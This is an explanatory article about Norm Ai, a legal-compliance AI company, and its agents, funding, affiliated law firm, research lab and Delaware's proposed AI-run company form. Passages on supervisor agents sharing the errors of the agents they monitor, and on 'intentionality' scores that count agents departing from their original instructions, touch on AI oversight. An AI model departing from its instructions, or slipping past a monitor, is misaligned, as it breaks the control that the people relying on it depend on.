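A missing branch can do more damage, because it may let a violation through. An email usually has to go to more than one person to count as an advertisement, but a single recipient is enough if the email includes hypothetical performance, such as the returns a strategy would have earned in years when nobody used it. (This exception has exceptions of its own, including one for replies to a client's unsolicited request.) A tree built only on the usual rule would stop after finding one recipient, and so would clear an unprompted email that promotes such figures to one prospective client.

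Even with a correct tree, a language model that is highly accurate on single questions can produce an unreliable review, because small error rates add up. Suppose a review needs 100 judgments and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Actual reviews are more reliable than this suggests, since many wrong answers would not change the verdict and many documents use only part of a tree.

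The visible path through the tree is more helpful for catching an agent's wrong objections than its wrong approvals, because the person who wrote a sentence has a reason to look at an objection and dispute it, but nobody has much reason to look at an approval. Lawyers can reduce the risk of wrong approvals by telling the model to object in doubtful cases, but then people have more false alarms to review and save less time.

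The law can also change after the lawyers have finished. If an advertisement shows the return on a single investment before fees, the marketing rule requires the return after fees too. On 19 March 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against an adviser who left out the second figure if the advertisement met four conditions. It must label the figure as a return before fees, show the whole portfolio's returns both before and after fees, give these at least equal prominence, and cover the whole period of the single investment. The wording of the rule stayed the same, so a company that watched only for amendments would have missed the change. Because staff answers have no legal force, a cautious client might prefer to keep to the stricter reading, and the client layer of the tree is a good place to record that preference.

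No public figures show how often the first agents made such mistakes. Healy places the start of systematic testing between late 2024 and mid-2025. But by June 2024 the company was already publicly claiming that its agents made compliance analysis more accurate, and large firms were using them. The early evidence for the agents' accuracy is therefore mostly the company's own claims and its clients' willingness to pay.

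### Engineers, lawyers and advisers

At launch the team was made up of AI engineers and lawyers in New York, according to Norm Ai (2024). The same year, the company started calling the lawyers who built its agents legal engineers. According to a later job advertisement, copied in an online profile of Nay, applicants needed a law degree and at least three years as an associate at a law firm, but would not need to write code. The advertisement listed recruits from large firms such as Sullivan & Cromwell and Davis Polk, and from FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers.

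New legal engineers now take a several-week training course and must earn a certificate before they build anything for a client. Norm Ai employs them as non-practising lawyers and states that it does not give legal advice. Despite the promise about code, Healy reports that legal engineers began writing software in late 2025, using AI tools that let people who had never programmed do so. Nay (2026), in *legal quants on wall st*, counted 50 attorneys writing software by April 2026, none of whom had written code before joining.

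Few of the first engineers are known by name. One is Matt Neary, who joined in March 2024, according to The Org's *Matt Neary*. He had worked at the data company Kensho and then at the investment firm Farallon, where he helped build software for investment decisions. It is not publicly known whether Nay brought anyone with him from Skopos Labs, Brooklyn or CodeX. Nay is the only staff member with a confirmed link to those organizations, though a full list of early employees might show others.

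The company also recruited a regulatory advisory board with four founding members. Susan Dudley had run the White House office that reviews federal agencies' draft regulations, and Troy Paredes had been an SEC commissioner. Kate Karas had been the top lawyer at Chime, a financial technology company. Vanessa De Simone, formerly of the SEC's enforcement division, was chief compliance officer at the investment firm Coatue. Her job made her a good judge of what a compliance department would buy, but Coatue was also an investor in Norm Ai and had led its first funding round.

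### The seed round and the first customers

Norm Ai announced that seed round, of $11.1 million, on the same day as the founding essay. Besides Coatue, the investors were Haystack, M13, Basis Set, Expa, Atypical Ventures and individual AI researchers, including the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. Fenwick, the law firm that represented the company, lists the same amount and investors. Expa's *Why We Invested* (2024) also lists a co-author of OpenAI's GPT-4 among the individual investors. Atypical Ventures also invested in Brooklyn's parent company.

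The company said it already had clients ranging from small businesses to Fortune 100 companies, the 100 largest in the US by revenue. Nay declined to discuss individual clients with Bloomberg Law, so outsiders could not check the claim. Five months later, Valdich and colleagues reported that the clients included several large financial firms, but did not name them either.

Nay told Bloomberg Law that the team concentrated on financial services because demand was greatest there. According to Expa, the heads of large financial institutions had hundreds of uses for generative AI in mind, but strict and changing rules hindered them. Expa also saw that large customers were willing to pay for help. The first agents checked material published by asset managers, broker-dealers and insurance companies.

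Marketing material also suited the method. Financial firms produce a lot of it, it is mostly text, and the rules for it are detailed enough to break into questions. Firms can review it before publication, when a person still has time to catch an agent's mistake. A person would have much less time to step in if an agent were supervising other AI systems as they acted, as Nay envisaged in his essay.

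## Growth from compliance software to an affiliated law firm

Norm Ai's first large customers were financial firms, and from June 2024 such firms also supplied much of its capital. The venture arms of Blackstone, Bain Capital, New York Life, Citi and TIAA invested in the $27 million round that Norm Ai announced that month. The investment firm Coatue led the round, as it had led the seed round, and one of its partners, Sri Viswanath, joined Norm Ai's board.

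### The funding rounds

| Announced | Amount | Leading investor | Sum of rounds | Total stated by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (seed) | $11.1 million | Coatue | $11.1 million | none |
| June 2024 (Series A) | $27 million | Coatue | $38.1 million | more than $38 million |
| March 2025 | $48 million | Coatue | $86.1 million | $87 million |
| November 2025 | $50 million | Blackstone | $136.1 million | more than $140 million |
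| July 2026 (Series C) | $120 million | Khosla Ventures | $256.1 million | more than $260 million |

Norm Ai (2025) announced the $48 million round without naming its series, but it was probably the Series B. The new investors included Vanguard, Craft Ventures and Marc Benioff, a founder of Salesforce. Coatue led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent-powered compliance automation startup Norm Ai raises $48M* (2025). The timeline on Norm Ai's home page, *Setting the Norms of Agentic Law*, dates this round to January 2025 and the Series C to June 2026, which may be when the deals closed.

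The company's stated total is at least $3.9 million more than the sum of the five rounds. The gap was already that large in November 2025, so the company probably raised the extra money before then. It may have come from Henry Kravis, a founder of the investment firm KKR, whom Nay (2026) named alongside Blackstone as a new investor. The size of his investment is not public.

Norm Ai (2026) announced the Series C at a valuation of $1.2 billion. If that figure includes the new money, the investors bought a tenth of the company. LawNext reported valuations of $11 billion for Harvey and $5.6 billion for Legora, which sell AI tools to lawyers. Valuations reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and Norm Ai doesn't publish what it earns now.

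### Investors as customers

Blackstone has invested in Norm Ai since June 2024, and its legal and compliance department uses Norm Ai's software to review regulated content. Blackstone's chief legal officer, John Finley, called the software "highly impactful" in RegTech Analyst's *Norm Ai lands $50m as Blackstone backs AI law push*. Blackstone is also a client of Norm Law, the law firm affiliated with Norm Ai, and is helping to shape the firm's services. Tony James, a former president of Blackstone, has also invested in Norm Ai.

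Other investors have similar ties. Bain Capital uses the software internally and hires Norm Law for deals. Justin Rattigan, formerly general counsel of Bain Capital Ventures, is now a partner at Norm Law. Pulse 2.0's *Norm Law* reported that Bain Capital Ventures expected to keep working with him. Coatue is also a Norm Law client. The law firm Fenwick represented Norm Ai in the Series C and also invested.

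New York Life and TIAA have each invested in three rounds, but there is less evidence that they are customers. In June 2024, Joel Albarella of New York Life Ventures praised the platform as an opportunity for the insurance industry, and Wayne Baker of TIAA Ventures said he looked forward to working with Nay's team. Neither said his company used the product.

TIAA already had a connection to Nay through Brooklyn, in which TIAA Ventures and Nuveen, TIAA's asset manager, had bought a stake in 2023. Nay was still Brooklyn's chairman when TIAA Ventures backed Norm Ai, according to Valdich and colleagues. Atypical Ventures also backed both companies, but its connection to Nay may have started with Norm Ai, because that investment became public in January 2024, eleven months before Brooklyn's parent announced its funding.

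Customers who own shares have a reason to praise the product, so their statements are weak evidence of its quality. Blackstone's $50 million investment is stronger evidence, because its lawyers had already used the software.

Norm Ai's best-known measure of its reach is that its clients represent more than $30 trillion in assets under management, the money those institutions manage for other people. The figure doesn't measure Norm Ai's revenue or how much clients use its software. A firm with $1 trillion under management adds $1 trillion to the total whether it uses Norm Ai's agents to check every document or only one kind of advertisement, and about 30 such firms would account for the whole amount. The home page now gives $35 trillion in "combined assets". The $5.75 trillion in the June 2024 announcement counted investors' assets, so comparing it with the later figures doesn't show growth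 in customers.

### How Norm Law works

Norm Ai launched Norm Law in November 2025, when it announced Blackstone's $50 million. Norm Ai sells technology to companies' in-house legal teams, while Norm Law is a separate New York partnership whose attorneys advise clients as outside counsel. The company calls Norm Law "AI-native", meaning its founders designed the firm around AI from the start.

In the American Arbitration Association's *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Nay explained how work is divided between agents and lawyers. When the documents for a deal arrive, an agent reviews them before any lawyer does. Legal engineers and partners have already built knowledge of that type of deal into the agent, with a second layer for the client's past deals and preferences. Norm Ai's compliance agents have a similar client layer. A lawyer admitted to the bar supervises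 the agent's work on the deal and signs off on it.

Nay contrasts this with using AI as a "copilot", where a lawyer has to supply the background again for each new task. He also argues that a trained agent retains knowledge of the client that a junior lawyer would take elsewhere after resigning. The agent also benefits the law firm, because a client that changes firms may have to leave it behind.

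The agents cover real estate, investment funds, private equity, venture capital and regulatory work, mainly involving the SEC. Norm Law doesn't currently focus on disputes or deals that could ruin a client. To lead the firm, it hired Mike Schmidtberger, who had chaired the executive committee of Sidley Austin, one of the world's largest law firms, from 2018 to 2025. By April 2026 it had 40 attorneys, according to Huber's *A fancy deck and a round of funding* in the Global Legal Post. LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026) reported that it opened a Washington office in August. One of the partners who joined then was Lindsey Savage, Blackstone's former head of commercial contracts.

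Norm Law says it charges by outcome instead of by the hour. In practice it agrees on a price in advance for a deal or a document, often based on what the client has paid for similar work. This resembles a fixed fee, and the price doesn't necessarily depend on whether the client gets the result it wants. Nay accepts that the method rules out work whose scope neither side can predict. He prefers long relationships with large clients, so that matters that take less time than expected make up for those that take longer.

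Norm Ai argues that this pricing passes the benefits of AI to the client, but whether it does depends on the price. Suppose a client used to pay $50,000 for 50 hours of work, and agents cut the lawyers' time to 20 hours. At the old hourly rate, the bill would now be $20,000. At a fixed price of $50,000, the law firm would keep the whole $30,000 saving, and at $35,000 the firm and the client would split it equally. A fixed price also rewards the firm for spending less time on review, which is the main protection against an agent's mistakes, though a firm that wants to keep a large client still has a reason to review carefully.

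### Ownership, independence and liability

When Norm Law opened, the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi wrote in LawNext that the most obvious question was how bar regulators would view it. The New York State Bar Association explains in an ethics opinion that Rule 5.4 of the state's professional rules bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with nonlawyers. The rule also restricts partnerships between them. Norm Ai has outside shareholders, so it can't simply own a New York law firm. A separate partnership is the obvious way around the problem.

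Norm Law still has to pay Norm Ai for its technology, on terms that are not public. A fixed price would make Norm Ai an ordinary supplier, but a percentage of Norm Law's fees could look like fee sharing. Norm Ai's shareholders profit from the law firm's growth only if some of the firm's income reaches Norm Ai, and those payments become harder to reconcile with the rule against fee sharing the more closely they follow legal fees.

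Arizona allows nonlawyers to own law firms, and the legal technology company Eudia opened one there in September 2025. Eric Dodson Greenberg, who advises Eudia, argued in *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) that outside investors would build competitors to traditional firms. In his view, traditional firms earn much of their profit from repetitive work, such as document review, that AI can take over.

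Rule 5.4 is meant to protect lawyers' independent judgment, and Norm Law's close ties to investors could put pressure on that independence. Its venture capital practice represents both start-ups and the funds that invest in them. A start-up could hire Norm Law to negotiate with a fund that owns shares in Norm Ai, the firm's technology supplier and affiliate. The start-up would want to know about that connection before taking the firm's advice. The podcast's host introduced Nay as chief executive of both Norm Ai and Norm Law, but the companies' statements in July and August 2026 give him that title only at Norm Ai.

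Ambrogi also wrote in July 2026 that the affiliated law firm makes the company's AI answerable for the quality of legal work in a way that a software vendor's product is not. A client harmed by bad advice would probably seek compensation first from Norm Law, whose lawyers approved the advice. Norm Law's contract with Norm Ai would determine whether it could recover the loss from the company.

The firm's main answer to these concerns is the lawyer's sign-off. Nay says "nothing goes out the door" without supervision by a member of the bar. He also says testing shows where lawyers can rely on an agent without rechecking everything. That saves time, but it makes the quality of the tests important, because lawyers check least closely where the tests have found no problem. Norm Ai has not published accuracy figures for its agents. Its public claims are mostly about speed. For example, Nay said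 in March 2025 that the software cut work from days to minutes.

Kent Zimmermann, who advises law firms on strategy, told Huber that AI-native firms would most likely keep a niche in routine legal work. He would want to see revenue, client retention and evidence that the work had held up "in any adversarial or high-stakes context". Norm Law declined to tell Huber how it planned to expand into a full-service firm. Bloomberg Law's earlier article, *Former Sidley Leader Embraces ‘Future,’ Joining AI Law Firm* (2026), reported that Nay would not say how many clients Norm Law had. In the same article, Schmidtberger was more modest than the firm's marketing and expected Norm Law to "coexist very comfortably" with large firms. The firm has added practice areas since its launch, but its clients are still mainly financial companies.

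### Research after Stanford

Nay's research at Stanford CodeX continued inside the company. Norm Ai became a corporate affiliate of CodeX in August 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *Norm Ai joins Stanford’s Center for Legal Informatics (CodeX)* (2025). This lets the company take part in the centre's research on AI agents and contribute an industry view.

On 16 April 2026, Norm Ai (2026) announced its own research group, the Legal AGI Lab. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The lab studies how well agents reason about law, and how courts and regulators should treat agents that sign contracts or cause harm. The lab's projects include tests with Norm Law's partners and simulated contract negotiations, according to Norm Ai's *The Legal AGI Lab*. Nay says the lab also tests whether agents could meet fiduciary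 duties, the subject of one of his 2023 papers.

In another project, legal professionals try to tell an agent's work from an expert's. The company calls this a legal Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can distinguish its conversation from a person's. If they can't tell the difference, the agent has matched the expert's style and perhaps the expert's reasoning. It may still be wrong about the law, and fluent writing makes mistakes harder to notice.

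The lab's best-known figures concern intention, which often matters in contract, criminal and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Courts usually infer what someone intended from their conduct. With Gervais, his co-author from 2023, Nay studied whether AI agents behave in ways that would lead a court to infer intention. Nay (2026) reported in *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an average "intentionality" score of 9.48, up from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, which came out in March 2024.

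Experts assigned these scores for four kinds of behaviour:

- acting autonomously
- persisting with a goal
- signalling agreement, or giving others reason to rely on the agent
- departing from the original instructions while still pursuing a recognisable aim

In the article, Nay doesn't report how many experts took part, what tasks they judged or how closely they agreed. The compared models also differ in both age and size. Haiku was the smallest model in its family and Opus is Anthropic's larger line, so some of the rise may reflect the choice of models.

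A high score doesn't show that a model has a mind, and Nay doesn't claim that it does. The score also can't settle a legal case, because it averages several kinds of behaviour. In a fraud case, for example, a court asks whether the defendant meant to deceive a particular person about a particular fact. Nor does the score measure obedience to the law, since an agent that persistently pursues an illegal goal could also score highly.

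### Agents that supervise other agents

In January 2024, Nay predicted that Norm Ai's agents would one day check the actions of other AI systems. By July 2026, the company reported that customers were increasingly using them this way. SiliconANGLE describes the supervising agent as a second layer of checking before work reaches a person. Norm Ai has not named any customers for this service or disclosed the number of deployments. It planned to spend part of the Series C on developing the service.

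A second agent helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an AI agent that advises investors makes an error in 5% of its messages, and a supervisor agent catches 90% of those errors. Only 0.5% of messages then reach clients with an error. But if both agents run on the same language model, the supervisor may miss the errors that the adviser tends to make. If it catches only half of the errors, 2.5% of messages reach clients with an error, five times as many. The supervisor must also be able to hold a message back, because reporting an error after the client has acted is too late to prevent harm.

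### Delaware's proposed AI company

In 2023 Nay and Gervais warned that an AI system might end up running a company with no human members. Three years later Nay helped to promote a legal form for businesses run by AI. He and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, set out the plan in Fortune on 14 July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing the framework with industry.

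An AI agent would manage the daily business of an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. The company could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its single owner, a person or an organisation, would have to give it enough money and would generally not be liable for its debts. The state would admit AICs only to a supervised 30-month trial, could shut them down, and would bar them from banking.

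Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and repeat Nay's 2023 point that a legal form gives victims someone to sue. How much that right is worth depends on how much money the AIC has. If an AIC with $100,000 causes $1 million of damage, its victims lose at least $900,000 unless it has insurance or a court makes the owner pay. The draft makes exceptions to the owner's protection for cases such as fraud and deliberate lawbreaking, but an agent could cause large losses without either. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the protection was too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

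Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez call democratically made law "the ultimate source of AI alignment". Yet Spotlight Delaware reported that applicants to the trial could ask for exemptions from Delaware regulations. Consumer protection and criminal law would still apply in full, and a committee, not the AI companies, would decide each request.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objected that the plan's public advocates were the official who would help run it and the founder of a company that helped design it. Norm Ai could also gain customers, since AI-run companies would need to check their conduct against the law. On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware for documents on the proposal, including industry's role in it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the bill was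 still an unintroduced draft on 19 November. The bill would exempt many of the records that AICs submit to state regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public might learn little about how the trial went.
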